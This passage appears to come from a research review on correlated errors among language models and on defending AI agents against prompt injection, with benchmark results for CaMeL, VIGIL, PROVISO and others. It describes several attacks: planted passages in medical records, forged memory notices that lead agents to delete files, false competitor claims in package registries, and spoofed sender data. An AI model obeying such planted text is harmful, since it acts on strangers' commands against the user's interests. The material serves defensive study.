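The most useful defence was to show the model only one report from each group of detected copies. In a test with real articles, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from about 60 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for rewrites. When the rewrites contained invented details, the share was 34 percent. The defence does not help when two sites agree on a lie and write it up separately, because there are no copies to remove.

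### Counting each source once

When a clinical trial leads to several papers, the established practice in medicine is for reviewers to link them and count the trial as one study, while keeping the useful details from each paper. Language models give such papers too much weight even when they can recognise that the papers share a trial, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026).

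An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. Whether this helps depends on how closely the reports from a source are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested it with two sources that each sent three reports, every one of them correct 65 percent of the time. When all three reports from a source agree, they are worth the following number of independent reports:

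| Correlation between a source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Counting the source once is therefore exactly right only when the reports are perfect copies. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol precisely followed the instruction to count the source once in all 744 test cases, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones. The instruction also worsened the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's results when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

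Engineers who combine tracks from several sensors have the same difficulty, because an object's unpredictable movement can cause related errors in every tracker following it. If the engineers know how strong this dependence is, they include it in the calculation. Otherwise, they can use covariance intersection, which avoids overconfident estimates but may discard useful information.

Database researchers have tried to use the data itself to detect when sources copy one another. In a 2009 example from *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a simple vote among five sources was wrong about three of five researchers, because copying had multiplied one source's errors. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains how to use shared errors to detect copying. Two accurate sources have many correct facts in common even without copying, but independent sources rarely give the same false value,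 so many shared errors suggest that one copied the other.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

That reasoning fails for language models, which share many mistakes without copying each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, two wrong models chose the same option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

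Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel's members with better models may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

A vote among such models can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models, which answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was often outvoted because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

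Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective sources to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Differences in difficulty between questions explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall.

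Adding more voters does not solve this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the number of voters grows without limit:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each voter's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how much of the voters' judgement comes from a shared component. Models from different families had an average measured ρ of about 0.6. If each model is 80 percent accurate, the formula gives the vote an error rate of 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single model. If the errors were independent, the vote's error rate would approach zero. When one model was asked the same question several times, its answers were almost perfectly correlated, so voting on them brought practically no gain.

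Li and Hai also chose the number of votes required for approval as a tracker's designer chooses M, by weighing false acceptances against false rejections. This reduced the average loss by 13 percent compared with a simple majority, and also accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to 16 percent. Correlated voters can still be useful, and most of the improvement came from setting the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is.

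A common recommendation is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of false claims that each model accepts. In their tests of 15 models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, the formula gives a drop in shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's own error rate at the original correlation would lower them to 4.2 percent. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller and disappeared under one of the two methods they used to read the models' judgements.

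We can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, each has made a mistake. But this test misses the error if both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### When every model leans the same way

Unanimity is more informative when models have opposite biases. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models from three companies which rules a simple program could check. For instance, a program can verify that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". On regulatory texts, two models called too many rules checkable and two called too few. When all four agreed that a program could check a rule, they were right 97 percent of the time.

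All four tended to call rules checkable when judging the internal rules of an AI agent that handles credit. Their unanimous verdicts were right 83 percent of the time, but calling every rule checkable would have been right 67 percent. Wrongly calling a rule checkable matters because a program would then approve actions that needed judgement.

Adding another model as a judge didn't help, since it tended to make the same mistakes as the panel. Rhodes instead had a model write a program for each rule and accepted the program only if it passed several tests. One test required the program to rely on records the agent could not write, so that the agent could not certify its own behaviour. The tests rejected five of the seven rules that the panel had unanimously misjudged, but they also rejected many good rules. The evaluation covered only 73 conditions from one agent.

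### One passage in every agent's context

Models also fail together when they read the same hostile text. A car's camera and radar receive separate signals, so an attacker may have to falsify both, but a passage planted in a shared document reaches every agent that reads it.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this in systems where several AI agents act as medical specialists and discuss a case. They altered a patient's record by adding one passage that argued for a wrong answer. Some passages gave the models direct instructions, while others imitated a clinical note, for example by citing an expert consensus. The table shows how often the passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

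| System | Underlying model | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% |
| MDAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% |
| MedAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% |
| Single model | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% |
| MDAgents | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% |

Discussion among agents gave some protection in MedAgents, but it made the Llama version of MDAgents easier to attack than a single model. In that version, a majority of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. Under attack, the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's, so an observer who relied on the majority would have mistaken it for an answer the agents had reached independently.

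When the researchers asked a model that had followed the passage to compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected the passage in 84 to 89 percent of cases. Based on this result, they built a defence that separates the findings in the record from the clinical judgements, removes judgements that the findings don't support, and has the system decide again. The defence cut the attack's success rate to between 4 and 7 percent.

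An attacker who could see the system's answers and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases. The defence does not check the findings, so it would not catch a falsified laboratory value. It also removes some correct notes, usually on questions that the model itself can't answer.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents reading the same feed could draw the same unsupported connection between items, even when none of the items was false. The agents accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

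### Four detectors and a check on raw data

The owner of a set of software tools can measure how often each is wrong, so agreement among them may seem safer to count than agreement among web pages. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested what happens when some tools start giving false reports. An AI investigator received reports from four detectors and had to label records of network connections as harmless or as one of five types of attack. Three detectors named the type of attack and were right more than 99 percent of the time. The fourth only separated normal from unusual traffic and was right 81 percent of the time.

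Zhang corrupted zero to three of the detectors by replacing their output with the same wrong label, so that they all reported attacks as harmless and harmless traffic as an attack. In the persistent version, the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of records, as a hacked tool would. In the sporadic version, the set of corrupted detectors changed from record to record. An investigator could also refer a record to a human, which counted as an error. The table shows accuracy for the persistent version before the slash and for the sporadic version after it.

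| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71 / 72% | 31 / 28% | 0 / 0% |
| Vote weighted by past reliability | 100% | 98 / 98% | 53 / 55% | 7 / 7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 100 / 87% | 45 / 84% | 0 / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | 100% | 72 / 64% | 29 / 34% | 7 / 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaided | 97% | 50 / 54% | 16 / 21% | 0 / 0% |
| Verification with a fixed rule | 100% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 83 / 80% |
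| Verification with Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100 / 100% | 91 / 92% | 87 / 88% |

When three detectors were corrupted, the majority vote always gave the attacker's answer. Even one corrupted detector made the vote considerably less reliable, probably because the weak fourth detector often gave the same answer or could not identify the type of attack.

Weighting each detector by its past accuracy helped against one corrupted detector. But that accuracy was measured before the corruption, so a corrupted detector kept a weight based on how well it had worked earlier.

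Dawid–Skene, a statistical method from 1979, instead estimates each tool's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Persistent corruption had opposite effects on this method depending on how many tools were corrupted. A single tool that was always wrong disagreed with the other three, so the method ignored it. Two tools that always gave the same wrong answer agreed with each other, so the method rated them almost perfectly reliable. When the corrupted pair kept changing, no two tools built up a record of agreeing on wrong answers, and accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 45 percent when the pair stayed the same.

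When one or two detectors were corrupted, the unaided language models in the table adopted the false label in at most 19 percent of cases, and most of their errors were referrals to a human. When three were corrupted, the models adopted the false label about half the time. In 95 percent of the explanations for a wrongly adopted label, the model cited the number of tools that agreed, which the attacker controlled. The models also performed poorly without tampering. On 300 records where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, Llama referred 63 percent to a human, while the better statistical methods resolved at least 99 percent correctly.

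When a corrupted detector reported high confidence, the models did not accept its false labels more often, but they referred more records to a human. An attacker could use this to overload the analysts even if the models accepted no false labels.

Zhang's own method adds a source that the corrupted tools cannot influence. It compares the raw connection data with stored examples of each type of traffic and calculates

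T(x, y) = (distance from x to the nearest example of any other type) / (distance from x to the nearest example of type y)

A score above 1 means record x looks more like type y than anything else. If the detectors conflict, or if this check contradicts their vote, the method examines the leading candidates more closely. Then either a fixed rule chooses the candidate the check supports, or a language model decides after seeing the detectors' reports and the check's result.

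Verification was much more accurate than voting once two or three detectors were corrupted. The language model improved on the fixed rule only when three detectors were corrupted, and it sometimes misread the evidence. In all 100 cases where a model using this method adopted a false label, the check had indicated the correct one, yet most of the explanations cited the check.

These results depend on an unusually accurate check, which labelled every record in the experiment correctly even without the detectors. Zhang therefore reran the tests with 5 to 30 percent of the stored examples deliberately mislabelled, which lowered the check's own accuracy to between 90 and 59 percent.

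With no more than one corrupted detector, the verification method was now only about as accurate as the check. When the check was wrong, the method overruled even four correct detectors. Treating the check as a fifth voter worked better, with at least 98 percent accuracy, because the uncorrupted detectors could outvote it. With three corrupted detectors, verification with a language model did better. It was right in 81 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the errors in the check, compared with 27 to 7 percent for the five-way vote.

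The better design therefore depends on how many tools an attacker has corrupted, which the investigator usually does not know. Zhang concludes that verification "moves trust to the check", whose accuracy someone then has to measure and protect.

The experiment used laboratory traffic from 2017, small language models and an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. It also assumed that the raw data were genuine. An attacker who disguises the traffic itself could mislead both the detectors and the check, because they read the same data.

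## Confirming a fact and obeying an instruction

In Zhang's experiment, the investigator could check a suspect report against the raw data because every record had a correct label. An instruction has no such label, so if a hacked tool had told the investigator to delete a log file, checking the raw data would not have helped decide whether to obey.

This is a problem for the sixth premise, that what the agent confirms is what its action depends on. A car brakes because something is in its way, and a confirmed track is evidence that something is, whoever put it there. An AI agent, however, reads text, which can state a fact, make a request or give a command. Finding the same command in several places is evidence only that several people want the agent to obey it.

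### Ten websites and one bank

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare suppliers, and ten websites contain an instruction for AI agents to forward the user's contract to a certain address. In the best case for counting, ten different people wrote these sites independently. The instruction then easily passes a 3-of-10 rule, but the agent has confirmed only that ten strangers want the contract. The user decides whether the agent may send it, and no number of strangers can give permission on the user's behalf.

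Suppose the user asks when a bank opens, and the bank's own page gives 9:30. An agent that requires two sources would reject this answer. But the bank sets its own hours, so its page is better evidence than ten business directories that may have copied an old version of it. The agent still has to check that the page belongs to the bank and is up to date. The bank also has authority only over its own affairs, so an instruction on its page doesn't give the agent permission to forward the user's contract, and the page is a poor source for a rival bank's hours.

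An agent sometimes has to use outside text to choose an action. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) discusses an example from AttriGuard, an earlier defence, in which a user tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language then determines who receives the email, although the page's author has no rights over the user's mailbox. This is legitimate because the user made the choice depend on the page. A user can also delegate authority, for example by telling the agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks. In both cases the permission comes from the user's request, not from the wording of the page or the email.

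### Models as judges of authority

One approach is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. Two papers from 2026 suggest that models don't apply such rankings reliably. *IH-Benchmark* covers 2,688 scenarios and reports that models that resist a conflicting instruction from a user may still follow one in a tool result. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, models had to rank up to 12 levels of authority across 853 tasks, and leading models were right about 40 percent of the time.

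The order of the text can also affect which instruction a model follows, although order has nothing to do with authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 models with up to five instructions that could not all be satisfied in one reply. For every model, predictions of which instruction it would follow improved when they accounted for the position of the line stating the task.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, examined what models do when a stored memory contains a false claim of authority. The agent managed files and had a tool for deleting them. Its memory held a genuine rule to preserve a project folder, along with a forged notice to clean up files. Leong wrote 50 versions of the notice and tested 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The average deletion rate depended heavily on what counted as a deletion:

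| What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A delete command that names the protected folder | 1.21% |
| The same, plus commands that name a folder containing it | 12.9% |
| Any delete command | 20.2% |

Leong fixed the narrowest rule before collecting the data and chose the middle one after seeing the data. The middle rule is arguably closer to what a user cares about, because deleting a parent folder would normally delete the protected folder too. The tool in this test was simulated, so no files were lost.

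Models also acted on requests that claimed no authority. In a separate test of ten models, the memory held a casual request from a colleague to delete some old files, with a reason but no official title or priority. Each model obeyed in 71 to 150 of its 150 trials, and six obeyed this request more often than a forged official notice. No rule in that test prohibited deletion. Leong interprets the result as a readiness to act on unverified memories.

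A false claim of permission had a different effect when a rule prohibited the requested action. Leong gave three models read-only access and had the user ask for a deletion. A stored note claiming that permissions had been temporarily raised led to a delete command in 53 of 150 trials, while an equally long note giving a practical reason never did. However, 50 of the 53 came from GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

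Telling a model to examine the record before acting can help, but the wording matters. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with one set of instructions and in all 150 with another. Most models did well when the developer's instructions explicitly prohibited deletion. The 15 models tested issued a delete command in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76 percent), and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those. A developer who has tested one model with one set of instructions therefore can't assume that another combination will be safe.

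Leong then moved part of the decision outside the model. Ordinary software checked a cryptographic signature on each memory record before the model could read it, and checked every delete command against a token listing what the agent was allowed to delete. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and the agent deleted no file outside a token's scope in 1,350 trials. Because the software follows fixed rules, these results mainly show that the rules worked as written. They don't measure resistance to other attacks, such as stealing the signing key.

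The signature also can't show whether a record's author had any right to give the instructions in it. It only identifies the component that passed the record on. Leong tested a trusted component that signs text an attacker has written. The signature is valid, so the record reaches the model. When the system also held a valid token, the model deleted files within its scope in 31 of 42 trials.

### Planning before reading

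In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that models will remain vulnerable to injected instructions. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build such an agent and apply them to ten case studies. One, in which isolated models each read one document, resembles the document voting in RobustRAG.

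In another approach, the agent chooses its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to John Doe, the agent plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both, but it can still change the text of the email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea further. A model that sees only trusted input turns the user's request into a short program. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model that can't call tools. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and, before a tool call, checks the labels against a policy that determines which sources may supply which values. In the first example, the contract would not be forwarded however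 many websites contained the instruction, because the program made from the user's request has no step that sends it anywhere.

Other research groups have measured how much this protection reduces task completion. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while some of the text they read contains injected instructions. An undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5 percent of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and attacks on it succeeded 30.7 percent of the time. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to zero but also cut the number of completed tasks by more than half.

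*SPA* (2026) shows where such losses can come from. It describes an agent that also plans first, and tests it on AgentDojo with and without a check on where untrusted data may go. Without the check, planning first kept attack success at or below 0.4 percent. Adding the check stopped the last four of 949 attacks that had succeeded, but task completion fell from 53 to 29 percent. About half of all runs ended at the check, usually because the agent tried to use an untrusted tool result in a more sensitive tool call. Such a strict rule could stop an agent from booking an appointment at the time listed on the bank's own page.

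### Checking each step against the request

A fixed plan also can't adapt when a tool fails or returns something unexpected. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent revise its plan but checks each step before the agent carries it out. It first derives limits from the user's request alone. For a travel booking, these might allow only travel tools and payments to merchants. It then rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and false urgency while keeping the factual content. The agent explores possible next steps without executing them. A language model checks first whether a step stays within the limits and then whether the request requires it, and the agent executes only steps that pass both checks.

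Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 949 AgentDojo cases with hostile text in emails, web pages and similar content. They also built 959 cases in which the attacker controls a tool's description, results or error messages. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Model | Defence | Attacks through content | Attacks through tools | Tasks completed |
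|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | None | 38.9% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-max | CaMeL | 0% | 25.3% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-max | VIGIL | 0.3% | 8.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 16.7% | 58.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VIGIL | 0.2% | 12.0% | 40.8% |

Both defences nearly eliminated attacks through ordinary content. CaMeL did worse against hostile tools because the model reads tool descriptions while planning, so a false rule in a description can get into the plan. VIGIL reduced the share of tasks completed by 5 percentage points with Qwen3-max and by more than 24 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither defence kept agents very useful under attack. When the attacker controlled a tool, agents running Qwen3-max completed the user's task and resisted the attack in 28 percent of cases with VIGIL, compared with 12 percent with CaMeL.

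VIGIL did worst against attacks that contain no command, in which a malicious tool's description merely presents the tool as an improved version of a genuine one. These attacks succeeded 24 percent of the time with Qwen3-max and 38 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as with CaMeL. Removing commands from a description doesn't help much if the description just makes a false claim.

Under the rule in *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the type of action and its target need permission from the user or the system's operator, while other details may come from outside text. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice gives the amount but also contains a line directing the payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

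PROVISO uses a small neural network instead of applying this rule directly. The network learns from past outcomes to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, which may be a refusal. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 7 of 2,516 cases, or 0.28 percent. The agent completed 87.6 percent of tasks when it wasn't under attack and 85.4 percent when it was. The comparison includes six other defences but no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much PROVISO reduces the agent's usefulness.

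These results are weaker evidence for the rule itself than they may seem. In the AgentDojo test, PROVISO chose between two complete runs, each by an agent that already had a defence. On their own, the two defences had attack success rates of 0.20 and 0.32 percent, and both completed 84.5 percent of tasks when there was no attack. Choosing between them raised the number of completed tasks by three out of 97 and left the attack rate about the same. In a separate test on detecting malicious add-ons for agents, removing the labels that separate trusted from outside text changed the score by less than one point. Yan and colleagues also trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to defeat it.

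Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing defences that work at different points in a system. PROVISO's agent also ran on a different model from the ones Lin and colleagues used, so its 0.28 percent doesn't show whether it is safer than VIGIL.

### Who may make a claim about whom

An agent sometimes has to take the target of its action from outside text. If a user asks a coding agent to install a suitable software package, the package's name can only come from the registry. Louck and colleagues tested what happens when a publisher makes a false claim in the registry about a competitor. In their example, the publisher of a package called poolwarden describes it as the maintained successor to connreef and falsely claims that connreef is discontinued. The agent installs poolwarden, even though the registry's own data show that connreef's latest release is 14 months newer than poolwarden's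 and that connreef has 69 times as many weekly downloads.

The description contains no instruction, and the publisher posted it under its own name. When the researchers asked models which package they would install, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package, the one with the false sentence, in 90 of 90 cases, and gpt-oss-120b chose it in 66 of 90. Without the sentence, neither model ever chose it. Results also varied among newer models when they had to call an installation tool. GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43.

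Louck and colleagues argue that the agent should ask whether the publisher has standing to make the claim, meaning the right to speak on that subject. They write the rule as follows:

claim admissible if s = u, or if s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)

Here s is the speaker, u is the subject of the claim and p is the kind of claim. AUTHORITY(p) lists the parties the registry trusts to make claims of that kind. A publisher may describe its own package, and the registry may mark any package as outdated, but a publisher may not declare a competitor's package discontinued. The rule doesn't require anyone to check whether the claim is true.

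Telling the model who made a claim is not enough to stop the attack, which still succeeded in all 72 cases when each description was rewritten as a quotation from its publisher. The model repeated who had made the claim, then treated it as fact. A general warning that descriptions are unverified reduced the successful attacks to 51, and a note attached to the suspect sentence reduced them to three. Those three worked because the model mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package.

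The paper's own defence uses a language model to find claims about competitors and removes the sentences containing them before the agent decides. The table compares this defence with other methods on 131 attacks that had worked against undefended agents and on 348 honest choices.

| Method | Attacks stopped | Honest choices changed or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Remove claims made without standing | 130 | 0 |
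| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL has no ready-made policy for package registries, so Louck and colleagues wrote a strict one and a permissive one. The strict policy treats every package name from the registry as untrusted and therefore refuses the whole task. The permissive policy accepts names from the registry, including the attacker's, because CaMeL checks where a value came from and the attacker's package name does come from the registry.

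On a panel of 13 other models, about 10 percent of the successful attacks still worked after the sentence was removed. All the attack sentences in the main tests were artificial. The check flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings, but it would also flag an important, honest warning from a developer that someone else's package has a security flaw, unless the registry had put that developer on its list for security warnings.

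The rule also lets publishers lie about themselves. A package that falsely describes its own features passes, because the speaker and the subject are the same. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule therefore does not cover ToolHijacker, which they describe as the strongest published attack of this kind.

### False facts in permitted data

Permission checks share this limitation. They can establish that the invoice is allowed to supply the amount, but not that the amount is correct. In the schedule example, a false calendar entry ends up in the email to John Doe even though the agent follows its plan exactly. Louck and colleagues found the same exclusion in several other defences. One of them, PACT, lets a web page supply the body of an email but never its recipient, and explicitly does not defend against harmful content in the permitted part.

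Attackers can also falsify the information such checks rely on. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested hostile text that models mistake for trusted data, such as the name of a message's sender. Against leading defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, but these attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. In one demonstration, coding agents ran an attacker's commands because a comment seemed to come from the project's maintainer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

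Choi and colleagues want agents to separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data. This would protect the sender's name, but it wouldn't help if the real sender wrote something false.

Corroboration is still useful in such cases because the remaining question is factual. Louck and colleagues describe RAGShield, a system designed for attacks by insiders with valid credentials, whose documents pass every provenance check. It compares the claims in those documents with independent publications. This comparison works for official government figures because each has a correct value that other publications also report. It wouldn't work for the claim about connreef, since no independent source records whether a package's developers have abandoned it.

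Paying the user's invoice requires both kinds of check. Only the user can decide that account B should receive the money, so further documents naming account C don't matter. The invoice may supply the amount, but a typing error or a dishonest supplier could make it wrong. The user's original order is evidence of the correct amount, but a second copy of the invoice isn't, because it would contain the same error.
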